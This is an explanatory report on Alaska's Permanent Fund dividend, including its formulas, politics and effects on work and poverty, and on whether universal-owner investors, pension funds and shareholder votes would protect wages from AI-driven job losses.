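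The comparison with oil seems most accurate for companies that sell something scarce, as NVIDIA did while demand for its processors exceeded supply. It is weaker for model developers, whose high valuations depend largely on profits they have not yet made. Even where the comparison is accurate, only the United States can tax most of the rent. Norway collected its oil income as the owner of the resource, but it is only a small shareholder in American AI. If share prices already include the expected rent, a foreign fund pays for that rent when it buys the shares and can expect no more than a normal return.

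Norway saves its oil income and lives on the returns mainly because the oil will run out. If high AI profits last only until competitors catch up, the same reason applies to putting the tax revenue from them into a fund. If they last for generations, a government could tax them every year and spend the money immediately, without building a fund first.

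## How does Alaska pay residents from its fund, and what have the payments done?

Alaska also built its fund from oil money, but since 1982 it has paid residents part of the earnings in cash. In 2026 nearly 600,000 people qualified for a $1,000 dividend and a one-off $200 energy payment, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Children receive the same amount as adults. Recipients must be citizens, permanent residents or refugees who have lived in the state for at least a year.

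### The protected principal and the spendable reserve

Voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution, after legislators had quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million (Jones and Marinescu 2022, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*). The amendment requires at least 25% of Alaska's mineral royalties and similar income to go into the fund. The state can invest this principal but cannot spend it without another constitutional amendment. The fund's earnings go into a separate earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority vote.

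The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC, 2026), which manages the fund, reports these audited figures for 30 June 2026, the end of the state's fiscal year.

| Part of the fund | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Principal | 59.4 |
| Unrealised gains on the principal | 14.4 |
| Earnings reserve: committed to the state budget for fiscal 2027 | 4.0 |
| Earnings reserve: other realised earnings | 10.6 |
| Earnings reserve: unrealised gains | 3.5 |
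| Whole fund | 91.9 |

Unrealised gains are increases in the value of investments that the fund still holds. When the fund sells an investment, the profit goes into the earnings reserve.

The fund now depends far more on financial markets than on oil. In fiscal 2026 it received $535 million in royalties and realised $8.2 billion of investment income. It holds about $124,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents, less than a third of what Norway's fund holds per resident.

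Because the state can spend the reserve but not the principal, it could run out of spendable money in a long market slump while still owning tens of billions of dollars. The uncommitted realised earnings of $10.6 billion would cover less than three years of transfers at the current rate.

Inflation also reduces what the principal can buy. State law provides for a yearly transfer from the reserve to make up for this, but the legislature must approve each transfer. It approved none for fiscal 2026, when APFC estimated that $1.5 billion was due. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that legislators approved nothing in seven of the past twelve years. Over those twelve years they transferred $12.8 billion of the $17.5 billion that the law called for, including $4.8 billion in 2020.

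Deven Mitchell, who runs APFC, has pointed out that the money stays in the fund with or without the transfer. But skipping the transfer leaves more of the fund where a simple majority can spend it. The fund's trustees want the constitution to protect more of the fund. The fiscal 2027 budget does include a full transfer of $1.49 billion.

### How do the two formulas work?

Alaska's first dividend plan, in 1980, would have paid people more the longer they had lived in the state. The US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, so the state paid everyone $1,000 in 1982 instead. The formula that followed has three steps, as Justice Winfree explained in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017).

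1. APFC adds up the fund's net income for the last five fiscal years, leaving out unrealised gains, and takes 21% of the total.
2. The state moves half of that amount into a dividend account.
3. The state divides the money in the account by the number of eligible residents.

If the fund realises $5 billion a year for five years, the total is $25 billion, and 21% of that is $5.25 billion. Recipients share half of this, about $2.6 billion, so with 650,000 recipients each gets around $4,040.

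In 2018 the legislature limited what it may take from the fund each year for dividends and government services combined. The limit was 5.25% of the fund's average value at first and is now 5%. The average covers the first five of the previous six fiscal years, according to FindLaw's *Alaska Statutes Title 37. Public Finance § 37.13.140. Income*. The limit for fiscal 2027 is $4.0 billion, or 4.4% of the fund's value in June 2026. Norway's rule allows about 3%.

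A rise in the value of AI shares would affect the two formulas differently. If the fund's AI shares gained $1 billion in fiscal 2026 and kept that value, the gain would not affect the yearly limit in fiscal 2027, because the average leaves out the most recent year. The limit would be $10 million higher in fiscal 2028 and $50 million higher each year from fiscal 2032. Under the dividend formula, the gain would not count until the fund sold the shares.

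The 2018 law left the old dividend formula in place. Legislators have since generally kept to the law's limit on total withdrawals from the fund, but they have ignored the dividend formula.

### How the dividend became a yearly political choice

For more than three decades the formula seemed to set the payments automatically, although the legislature still approved the transfer every year. In 2016 it approved an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut this to $696 million, and residents received $1,022 each, about half what they had expected.

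State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to reserve the fund's income for dividends permanently, beyond the reach of a veto. Alaska's Supreme Court disagreed in August 2017. The state constitution prohibits earmarking revenue for a special purpose, and the court held that the amendment exempted only money going into the fund, not money coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", the court wrote.

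| Year | A larger amount that was possible | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $2,050 under the formula | $1,022 |
| 2019 | About $2,910 under the formula | $1,606 |
| 2022 | $5,500 in the Senate's plan | About $3,200, including energy relief |
| 2025 | $3,900 in the governor's budget | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $3,650 in the governor's budget | $1,200, including energy relief |

The 2019 estimate comes from *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part* (2026) by Brad Keithley, who campaigns for the full dividend. In 2022, according to the Peninsula Clarion's *After House balks at bigger figure, budget OK'd with $3,200 payout*, negotiators agreed on a payment of $3,850, partly from a savings account that the legislature can use only with a three-quarters majority in each chamber. The House fell one vote short, which cost each resident about $650.

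In 2025 the governor proposed a $3,900 dividend in a budget with a $2.1 billion deficit, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Legislature finalizes $1,000 PFD, vote expected as soon as Tuesday* (2025). Legislators cut the dividend to $1,000 and ended with a small surplus. That was the lowest dividend ever after adjusting for inflation, and the 2026 dividend is also $1,000.

### The 2026 dividend and the old formula

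Sabbatini's *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* gives the cost of each dividend politicians considered for 2026. The table compares these costs with the $4.0 billion the state takes from the fund in fiscal 2027.

| Dividend | Cost | Share of the $4.0 billion | Left for government services |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (paid) | $674 million | 17% | $3.3 billion |
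| $1,500 (House plan) | $992 million | 25% | $3.0 billion |
| $3,650 (old formula) | $2.4 billion | 60% | $1.6 billion |

By October, Keithley's *The Friday column* (2026) put the formula dividend at roughly $3,900. The higher figure probably reflects the fund's record realised income in fiscal 2026. Residents received a little over a quarter of that amount, or just under a third with the energy payment.

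The energy payment came from extra oil revenue. War between the United States and Iran had pushed the price of Alaskan oil to about $116 a barrel in May, above the $62 the state had forecast in January.

Alaska now spends most of the money from its fund through the state budget, much like Norway. The fund's $3.8 billion transfer in fiscal 2026 supplied about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted general revenue, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The transfer for fiscal 2027 is about $5,400 per resident, of which a recipient gets $1,000 in cash.

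### Do people work less when they get the dividend?

Economists generally expect people to work a little less when they have more income from other sources. This is hard to test in Alaska because nearly everyone there gets the dividend, so researchers have no group of similar Alaskans without it to compare them with.

Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights so that the average closely matched the real Alaska's employment, industries, ages and education from 1977 to 1981, before the dividend began. For employment, the states in the average were Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. If the dividend discouraged people from having a job, employment in Alaska should have fallen below employment in the synthetic Alaska after 1982.

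| Outcome, 1982–2014 | Alaska compared with synthetic Alaska | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16 or over with a job | +0.1 percentage points | −3.0 to +3.3 |
| People aged 16 or over working part-time | +1.8 percentage points | +0.4 to +3.2 |
| Weekly hours of people with a job | −0.8 hours | −1.8 to +0.2 |

Employment hardly differed. Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison 1,836 times with other states and starting years, and 94% of these placebo tests produced a larger gap than Alaska's. But the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall of 3 percentage points, which would mean that about one worker in twenty had stopped working.

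Part-time work rose by 17%, mostly among married women. Some people may have cut their hours, or others who would not otherwise have worked may have taken part-time jobs. The result is also less reliable than it looks, because it shrinks to nearly zero when Jones and Marinescu compare Alaska with Washington alone, or when they match states by their dependence on oil.

They suspect that two effects largely offset each other. Studies of lottery winners imply that a payment of this size should lower employment by 1.7 percentage points. But people spend much of the dividend locally, which creates jobs, and studies of government spending suggest that this adds about 1.0 point. The remaining fall of 0.7 points would be too small to detect. Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskans with one another in a 2018 study and found that the dividend reduced working hours. Their method could not measure jobs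 created by extra spending across the whole state, so the two results are compatible.

In a 2017 survey of Alaskans, 55% said the dividend made no difference to work incentives or people's willingness to work, 21% said it had a positive effect, and 16% said it had a negative one.

### Poverty, spending and inequality

The evidence on poverty is clearer. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, estimated that Alaska's poverty rate would have been 2.1 to 4.2 percentage points higher between 1990 and 2019 without the dividend. Among Indigenous Alaskans in rural areas, where jobs are scarce, the dividend reduced poverty from 28% to less than 22%. Without it, up to 15% of Alaska's children would have lived in poor families, instead of 10%.

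These estimates subtract the dividend from families' incomes, so they exaggerate how poor families would have been without it if the dividend led some people to work less. The small effect on employment suggests that any exaggeration is modest. Berman also found that the dividend has reduced poverty less since 2000, because it has not kept up with inflation. The $1,000 payments of 2025 and 2026 have probably reduced poverty less than these averages suggest.

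People seem to spend a good part of the money soon after it arrives. The economist Lorenz Kueng estimated that households spend about 25 cents of each dividend dollar on nondurable goods. Jones and Marinescu cite his estimate and assume that durable goods bring the total to 50 cents. In the 2017 survey, 65% said they tended to use the dividend for recurring costs such as bills, heating fuel and credit-card debt.

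In a study described by the Peninsula Clarion, the researcher Amorim found that poorer parents often use the dividend to catch up with what richer parents already spend on their children. Richer parents typically save it or invest it in education, which may do more for their children in the long run.

This difference might help to explain a surprising result. Recent evidence points to the dividend increasing income inequality in both the short and the long term, according to a review by University of Alaska researchers summarised in Alaska Business' *What We Know About the Effects of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*. An equal payment should at first reduce inequality, since $1,000 adds 10% to an income of $10,000 but only 1% to an income of $100,000. To raise inequality, the dividend would have to change how much people work, save or invest by enough to outweigh that first effect. The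 poverty findings don't depend on such changes in behaviour, so they deserve more confidence.

Keithley used census data for 2010 to 2024 to calculate the share of Alaskan households' income that comes from interest, dividends, rents and royalties. This measure is closer to the question of who receives income from capital.

| Households | Without the Permanent Fund dividend | With the dividend as paid | With the full formula dividend from 2016 |
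|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| Other 90% | 3.2% | 7.1% | 9.5% |

The dividend more than doubled the percentage of income that the other 90% got from investments. The table leaves out any taxes or service cuts that a full dividend might have required, but it shows how effectively a public fund can give investment income to families who own few shares.

Research on health and safety has found some benefits and little harm. NBER's *Cash Transfers and Child Welfare* found that an extra $1,000 a year per household was associated with 25% to 30% fewer reports of physical abuse of children. The effect on birth weight is small at best. A New York University study described by the Juneau Independent found no link between the payments and serious injury or death, a common worry when many people receive cash at once.

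### What can a small dividend show about a payment large enough to live on?

Few people could leave a job because of $1,200 a year, but many more might if the payment were $20,000, roughly the federal poverty line for a single person in Alaska.

Jones and Marinescu argue that their results may still be relevant to larger payments. The average household received about $3,900 a year, worth around $119,000 over a lifetime, and the lottery research found little sign that larger sums have disproportionate effects. Even if they are right, the Alaskan data are too imprecise to be much use to a government considering larger payments. A payment of $20,000 would be about nine times the average dividend in their study, after inflation. Multiplying the confidence interval for employment by nine gives a range from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 30.

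Alaska's dividend comes from income on investments that are mostly outside the state, so spending it adds to demand within Alaska. If a country taxed its own residents to pay for a basic income, the tax would offset some of the added spending, and the policy might not create the extra jobs that seem to have protected employment in Alaska.

Alaska does not pay the dividend to make up for lost jobs. If AI removed many jobs, it would matter less whether a payment discouraged people from looking for work, and more whether they could live on it. Paying 650,000 people $20,000 each would cost $13 billion a year, about as much as Alaska's state budget and more than three times what the state now takes from the fund.

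The dividend has reached almost every resident for more than forty years. It has lowered poverty and caused no obvious withdrawal from work. Its history also shows that a popular payment can shrink while the fund behind it grows.

### Common property or money for schools?

Supporters of a full dividend believe the oil belonged to all Alaskans equally, so each is entitled to an equal share of the fund's earnings. Keithley compares the fund to a family trust, which pays its beneficiaries according to fixed rules. If the trustees kept most of the income to run the household, the beneficiaries would have good reason to object.

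On this view, a smaller dividend is a tax that is unusually harsh on the poor. Paying $1,000 instead of the formula amount of $3,650 takes about 9% from a person who would otherwise have $30,000, but less than 1% from a person who would have $300,000. Keithley notes that Berman has called such cuts "the most regressive tax ever proposed". In 2026 the Republican minority in the state House wanted to use the extra oil revenue for a full dividend, while the majority coalition preferred to spend more of it on services, according to News From The States' *Alaska House passes draft operating budget* (2026).

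Those who favour a smaller dividend reply that the state can't afford both. The governor's budget for fiscal 2027 included the formula dividend and ran a $1.5 billion deficit, which would have used up more than half of the state's main savings account. Jeremy Bynum, one of three minority Republicans who voted against drawing on those savings, said the numbers "still need to match" (KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026)).

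Everyone also shares in schools and other public services, and poorer families may depend on them most. Jones and Marinescu found tentative signs that Alaska spent less on education after the dividend began, though their comparison states matched Alaska poorly on education spending. Amorim warned that research on how parents spend the dividend cannot show what would happen if the state cut social services to pay for it.

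The 2026 budget included up to $144 million in one-time school funding, equal to about $220 per dividend. Paying the full dividend under the formula would have cost another $1.7 billion, about twelve times as much. The state could therefore pay for a modest increase in school funding by slightly reducing the dividend, but a full dividend would require large cuts elsewhere, heavy use of savings, or new taxes.

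This dispute often leaves out taxes. Alaska repealed its income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. Supporters of the dividend have a good case that an income tax would be fairer to poor families than a smaller dividend, because the richest residents would pay much more than the poorest. But the legislature has not passed one, and without new revenue or savings, each $100 added to the dividend takes about $65 million from schools and other services.

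## Do investors who own the whole market have the motive and the votes to protect wages?

Norway and Alaska share out investment income only after companies have earned it. Because shares carry votes, a large fund could in principle also influence how companies treat their workers. An investor in a single company has little reason to oppose a pay cut there, since lower wages usually mean higher profits, but some scholars argue that an investor in nearly every company has different interests.

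### What is a universal owner?

Robert Monks and Nell Minow, American specialists in corporate governance, introduced the term "universal owner" in 1996 for an investor so large and diversified that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. Norway's fund describes itself this way.

The theory grew out of a change in who held American shares. Hawley and Williams reported in *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* (1997) that by the 1990s, pension funds, mutual funds and similar institutions owned more than half of the equity of the 1,000 largest companies. In a later article they argued that these owners bear the cost of any inefficiency in the economy and gain from any improvement.

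Suppose a chemical company pollutes a river and a brewer downstream has to pay for cleaner water. Economists call the brewer's cost an externality because it doesn't appear in the chemical company's accounts. An investor who owns only the chemical company can ignore it. *Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism* points out that a universal owner, who invests across the whole market, can't escape such costs, so the policy that earns the most for one company may not earn the most for the portfolio.

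Environmental damage caused by companies in a portfolio can lower its returns through insurance premiums, taxes, more expensive supplies and losses from disasters. Urwin (2011), in *Pension Funds as Universal Owners*, cites an estimate that the 3,000 largest listed companies caused $2.15 trillion of such damage in 2008, equal to 6.7% of their revenue. The estimate covers greenhouse gases, water, pollution, waste, fish and timber, but not wages.

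The motive in this theory is purely financial, so a pension fund with a duty to earn returns could act on it without asking its members to give anything up.

### When does an investor gain by stopping a polluter?

Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, gives the condition in words: the investor's share of the cost must be smaller than its share of the benefit to the whole portfolio. For an investor who owns the same fraction of every listed company and pays for its own campaign, this becomes:

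s × (D − C) > A

Here s is the fraction of each company the investor owns, C is what the polluter must spend to stop polluting, D is the damage other companies in the portfolio avoid, and A is the cost of the campaign.

If C is $100 million and D is $150 million, an investor who owns 1% of every company would gain $500,000 before the cost of the campaign. A founder who owns 30% of the polluter and nothing else would lose $30 million. The other shareholders in the market would get 99% of the net gain without paying for the campaign, so each investor has a reason to leave it to someone else.

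D excludes harm to people outside the portfolio. Suppose instead that the pollution costs listed companies $60 million and fishing families $140 million. Stopping it would cost $100 million and prevent $200 million of damage, but the investor would lose $400,000.

In a larger hypothetical case from Condon, BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and both share prices fall by 20%. BlackRock's funds lose $6.3 billion on the two companies. Based on a climate model, the rest of the portfolio avoids $9.7 billion of damage over a century, in today's money, so the funds gain overall.

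Condon calls this an oversimplification. The result depends heavily on what other oil producers do. If state-owned or private companies made up for more than about a third of the reduction, the avoided damage would fall below $6.3 billion and BlackRock's clients would lose money.

### What changes when the harm is a pay cut?

Pollution can destroy more value than it saves the polluter, but a pay cut mainly moves money from workers to shareholders, including universal owners. A universal owner holds shares in the companies that pay wages but doesn't receive the wages, so it loses only if the cut harms those companies indirectly, through lost sales, unrest or higher taxes.

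Suppose a listed company replaces staff with AI and saves $100 million in wages. To estimate the lost sales, assume the following.

- People who lose income reduce their spending by 80 cents for every dollar lost.
- Listed companies would have made half of the lost sales.
- Each dollar of lost sales reduces the seller's profit by 30 cents and other people's pay by 70 cents.
- Nobody spends the extra profit, and the government and central bank do nothing.

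The dismissed workers spend $80 million less, so sellers' total profit falls by $24 million, half of it at listed companies. The sellers then pay less to their own staff and suppliers, who also cut their spending. Once every later round is included, listed companies lose about $27 million, but the portfolio as a whole is still $73 million better off.

Lost demand could cancel the entire gain from a wage cut only in an extreme case, where people spend every dollar they earn, listed companies make every sale and none of the new profit is spent or invested. Protecting wages therefore pays only if taxes and unrest add substantially to the cost. The next table compares a mild and a severe reaction to the same cut. The government taxes listed companies to replace 10% of the lost pay in the mild case and 60% in the severe one. The figures for unrest are guesses.

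| Effect on all listed companies, $ million | Mild reaction | Severe reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | +100 | +100 |
| Lost sales | −25 | −11 |
| Higher taxes on companies | −10 | −60 |
| Strikes, unrest and political instability | −5 | −40 |
| Total | +60 | −11 |

An investor with 1% of the market gains $600,000 in the mild case and should favour the cut. In the severe case, the investor loses $110,000 and should oppose the cut, even though the company that made it may still have a large net gain. Under universal-owner theory, investors would therefore protect workers in the severe case from a decision that benefits their employer.

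But the investor opposes the cut mostly because the government makes companies pay for the cut's effects. Workers lose $40 million in the severe case, after government support, and $90 million in the mild one. Under this theory, they therefore have less protection in the mild case, where they lose more.

The motive is weaker still when the harm comes later. At the 7% discount rate in Condon's example, $40 million of unrest 15 years from now counts as only $14.5 million today. That delay turns the severe case from a loss into a gain of nearly $15 million.

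The motive to protect wages also depends on where the workers live. The law professor Roberto Tallarita found that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America provide only 8% of the portfolio revenues of BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds, though more than half of the world's people live there. If AI replaces call-centre workers in India, their lost spending will barely affect a fund that holds mainly American and European companies.

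Employers sometimes have good reasons to pay well, such as keeping experienced staff. But any shareholder in the company shares those reasons, whether or not they own the whole market.

### May a pension fund count its members' wages?

A pension fund's members usually depend on wages as well as investments. Suppose a fund owns 1% of a company and its members make up the company's entire workforce. A pay cut that saves the company $100,000 costs the members that amount in wages and returns $1,000 to their fund. A trustee who considers only the portfolio would count this as a $1,000 gain, even though the members lose $99,000 overall.

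*Universal Ownership* (Eldar and Van Loo, 2023) uses this overlap between workers and owners to argue for spreading shares more widely. In the paper's model, a company whose owners are also its workers pays the wage it would pay in a perfectly competitive market, even if it has the power to pay less, because its owners would bear the loss from lower wages.

The model works only if managers respond to their owners' interests and workers own a great deal, and both conditions are far from met. Eldar and Van Loo calculate that the share of corporate equities and mutual funds owned by the bottom 90% of American households has fallen from about 22% to 11% since 2000.

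American law also prevents most trustees from using the broader calculation. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) requires them to act "solely in the interests of the participants and beneficiaries". *The Singular Role of Public Pension Funds in Corporate Governance* explains that regulators define those interests in financial terms. A trustee can support higher pay at a company if that would raise the fund's returns, but not because the members work there.

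Courts and regulators apply this standard to votes as well as investments. Mondaq's *Executive Order Directs DOL to Rewrite ERISA Proxy Voting Rules* reports that in January 2025 a federal court found American Airlines and its benefits committee had breached their duty of loyalty to 401(k) members by letting environmental, social and governance (ESG) aims affect how the plan was run, including how an investment manager voted its shares. In April 2026 the Labor Department warned that plans must vote "for the exclusive purpose of maximizing risk-adjusted return", according to PLANADVISER's *White House Reviews DOL's Alternate ESG Rule*.

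The department proposed a stricter investment rule in November. Under President Biden, trustees could use ESG factors to choose between otherwise equal investments (Weinberg, 2026, *News & Commentary*). The proposal would end that option and remove a provision on members' preferences (Almazora, 2026, *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*). If the department adopts it, a trustee could not choose a fund because it treats workers better, even when the expected returns are identical.

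ERISA does not cover state and local government plans, which have somewhat more freedom. In 1975 New York City's pension funds agreed to buy $2.5 billion of the city's debt to help it avoid bankruptcy. Members sued, but the court upheld the purchases because the city was a major contributor to the funds and guaranteed the pensions. It warned that the purchases would otherwise have been imprudent.

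A teachers' fund might make a similar argument if mass layoffs threatened the contributions that support it. That argument would apply to the members' own employer in a crisis, but probably not to wages across the economy. Some public funds invest partly to create local jobs. CalPERS, the Californian public employees' fund, had $53.7 billion invested in Californian projects and companies in 2022.

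*The Singular Role of Public Pension Funds* argues that the law should go further and let these funds follow the public's values. Members' pensions don't usually depend on the fund's returns, and voters can replace the officials in charge. But the average American public plan in one report held only 78% of the money it needed, so taxpayers might reasonably object to giving up returns.

In December 2025 a British minister promised legislation that would allow guidance for private pension trustees on systemic risks and members' standards of living, according to Parallel Parliament's *Pension Schemes Bill* (2025). According to Linklaters' *Pension Schemes Act 2026*, the House of Lords rejected the provision and the final law omits it.

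### Gosling's two tests

Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, proposes two tests for when universal-owner theory justifies action. First, there must be a credible, evidence-based mechanism by which reducing a risk would improve the portfolio's risk-adjusted returns. Second, there must be evidence that investors can reduce that risk without exposing their clients to excessive costs.

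Gosling applies both tests to the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. It is uncertain whether meeting that goal would be best for a portfolio, and investors have little power to bring it about. He therefore recommends modest measures, such as talking to companies about realistic goals and supporting better public policy.

Investors seem to have a weaker motive to protect wages than to limit climate change. Almost everyone agrees that severe warming would harm companies, and the dispute is about how much prevention is worth paying for. But it is uncertain whether protecting wages would help or harm companies, because that depends on how voters and governments react to job losses, which no investor can forecast with confidence.

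Company law makes the second test hard to pass. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, whose work Gosling discusses, point out that directors owe their duties to their own company. Directors have wide discretion, but they can't justify harming the company's long-term prospects by pointing to gains elsewhere in shareholders' portfolios. So an investor would have to persuade the board that keeping staff was good for that company.

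Even if investors persuaded all listed accounting-software firms to keep their staff, a private rival that replaced its staff with AI could charge less and take their customers. Workers at the listed firms might then lose their jobs anyway.

A law that applied to every employer would avoid this, so investors might protect workers more effectively by supporting public policy than by pressing one company at a time. Better unemployment insurance is one example. But investors would have a financial reason to support it only if it cost their companies less than the unrest it prevented would have.

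Jon Lukomnik and James Hawley have nevertheless listed AI among the systemic risks that investors should try to reduce, and others have added inequality. Gosling reports that critics on the political right see such lists as a way to bring progressive causes into investing without winning elections.

### Condon's more hopeful case

Condon thinks diversified investors have already begun to act as the theory predicts. By 2019, 360 institutions with $34 trillion in assets had joined Climate Action 100+, a campaign to get large polluters to cut their emissions. In 2017, shareholder proposals asking energy companies to examine the effects of a two-degree limit on warming won 41% of votes on average, and three won majorities. In 2018, shareholders withdrew 12 of 20 such proposals because boards had agreed to act.

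Index funds were among the most vocal supporters of climate disclosure, though better information about a company does little for an investor who can't sell its shares. Shareholders with concentrated holdings gave climate proposals less support. Condon sees both facts as signs that the index funds were protecting their whole portfolios.

Investors' interest in climate change may have other explanations. Dorothy Lund argues that the largest managers mainly want to please their clients, and Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani suggest that marketing may matter more to these managers than results. If so, that interest would fade when the cause became unpopular, which is roughly what happened. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that no environmental proposal won a majority in 2025 or 2026.

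Investors also asked the energy companies mostly for reports and long-term targets, which a board can accept at little immediate cost. Keeping workers whom AI could replace costs money every month. Even if Condon is right about climate change, her findings are only weak evidence that the same investors would defend wages.

### Does common ownership weaken competition?

An investor who gains by reducing the harm companies do to one another may also gain by reducing competition between them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Dual Class Shares in the Age of Common Ownership* (2022) explains that when one company competes aggressively, it can hurt others in the same portfolio.

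Suppose an investor owns 5% of each of two airlines. If one cuts its fares, it gains $60 million in profit while its rival loses $100 million. A shareholder who owns only the airline that cut fares benefits. The investor who owns both loses $2 million, and would prefer both airlines to keep fares high at the passengers' expense.

When two companies compete for engineers, higher wages reduce the profits of both, so an investor who owns shares in both would rather they didn't bid against each other. *Agents of Inequality*, a 2022 paper by Zohar Goshen and Doron Levit, links this common ownership to the decline of the American worker. On this view, investors who own the whole market are partly why wages are low.

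The best-known evidence comes from airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that ticket prices were higher where competing airlines shared more owners. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined this in 2022 and concluded that common ownership had not raised fares. Other researchers have found that managers' pay depends less on performance at companies that share more owners with their competitors, which would give managers less reason to compete.

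Scott Hemphill and Marcel Kahan question whether passive investors cause higher prices, because it is unclear how a fund manager would get an airline to raise its fares. Florian Ederer and Bruno Pellegrino estimate that consumers lose substantially more from industries having few companies than from those companies sharing owners. Condon also cites research that links common ownership to more investment in innovation, which may benefit customers.

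The size of the effect on competition is unsettled. Both the hopeful theory and the worrying one depend on managers responding to the interests of diversified shareholders, and neither effect will be large if managers ignore them. If managers do respond, pressure to hold down wages looks more likely than pressure to protect them, because lower wages raise profits immediately, while the benefits of protecting wages are distant and uncertain.

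### Who votes a saver's shares?

When a worker holds an index fund in a 401(k), the fund's manager, not the worker, votes the fund's shares in companies such as NVIDIA and Walmart. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street dominate index investing, so they vote on behalf of many millions of savers. Each usually votes the same way across all its funds, even though a clean-energy fund and an oil fund may have opposite interests.

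Large public pension funds have more control. CalPERS manages much of its portfolio itself, and elected officials oversee the funds of New York State and New York City. Many institutions pay proxy advisers such as Glass Lewis to recommend how to vote. In April 2026 the Labor Department issued guidance on when these advisers owe legal duties to a pension plan, according to Mayer Brown's *DOL Issues New Guidance Targeting Retirement Plan Proxy Voting* (2026).

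An index manager has little financial reason to run an expensive campaign. Suppose it holds 5% of every company for its clients and charges them 0.05% of assets a year. If a campaign raises the value of the whole market by $10 billion, the clients gain $500 million, but the manager earns only $250,000 more in annual fees. It also risks losing clients who dislike the campaign. Gosling therefore looks to pension funds and other asset owners to act as universal owners, since they keep the gain for their members.

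Pass-through voting gives some of the choice back to savers. The three largest managers have introduced versions in which a client typically picks a voting policy from a short list, such as following the board's recommendations or giving more weight to social issues, and the manager votes that client's portion of the shares to match. In a workplace plan, the employer or a committee usually picks the policy, so workers may still have no say. Eldar and Van Loo propose software that would collect shareholders' preferences and then either vote for them or send the preferences to the fund manager.

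This would make voting more representative of savers, but a person's votes would still depend on how much stock they own. The richest tenth of American households own most of the stock, so people who live mainly on wages would have a small minority of the votes even if every household voted its own shares.

### How do founders keep control?

At some AI companies, outside shareholders couldn't win a vote even if they all agreed. Meta and Alphabet gave their founders shares that carry ten votes each. Someone who owns 13.4% of a company through such shares has 60.8% of the votes if everyone else has one vote per share.

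Meta's founder had 60.8% of the votes at its 2026 annual meeting, and Alphabet's founders had 52.9% at theirs, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). In both cases, the founders own less than 20% of the company's economic value. Shareholder proposals to give every share one vote won 26.5% of the votes at Meta and 31.2% at Alphabet. If the founders voted against them, about two thirds of the other votes at each company were in favour.

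Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost all other matters, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote, according to Fortune's October 2026 account of the listing documents. Trustees without a financial stake might give more weight to workers than ordinary shareholders would, but savers whose index funds buy the shares have no say in choosing the trustees.

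A controlling founder is usually the opposite of a universal owner. *Controlling Externalities* (Wiwattanakantang, 2022) observed that Mark Zuckerberg had around 94% of his wealth in Facebook, and so had little financial reason to avoid harming other companies. The same concentration could make founders compete harder than diversified shareholders would like. That may help customers and the engineers these companies try to hire, but it doesn't help a bookkeeper whose employer buys their software.

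### How have shareholders voted on AI and jobs?

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority vote, though its directors may then lose support at the next election. Companies may leave out proposals that break certain rules. They used to ask the staff of the SEC, the securities regulator, to confirm that they could leave a proposal out, but the staff largely stopped doing this for the 2026 season.

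Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (2026) reports that environmental and social proposals declined while AI drew more attention. The number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time.

But average support for AI proposals at these three companies fell from 21.4% of the votes in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Average support for all shareholder proposals at large and mid-sized American companies was 24% in the first half of 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026).

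| AI proposal in 2026 | Company | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how data centres affect climate targets | Amazon | 18.4% |
| Report on risks from improper use of training data | Alphabet | 12.3% |
| Report on risks from improper use of training data | Meta | 10.2% |
| Report on how AI and automation affect the workforce | Walmart | 4.95% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% |

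Founder control explains part of the weak support at Alphabet and Meta. Among votes not held by the founders, about a quarter supported the proposals on training data. Amazon has no shares with extra votes, yet a proposal there to create an AI advisory council focused on workers also failed badly. Glass Lewis puts support for it at 0.001%, which is so low that it may be an error.

The vote at Walmart, which employs about 2.1 million people, is the most direct test of whether shareholders will use their votes on AI and jobs. The proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Workforce Implications of Adoption of AI & Automation at Walmart, Inc*, asked for a report on the principles Walmart uses to address and measure the effects of AI and automation on its workforce, but did not ask the company to keep jobs or raise pay.

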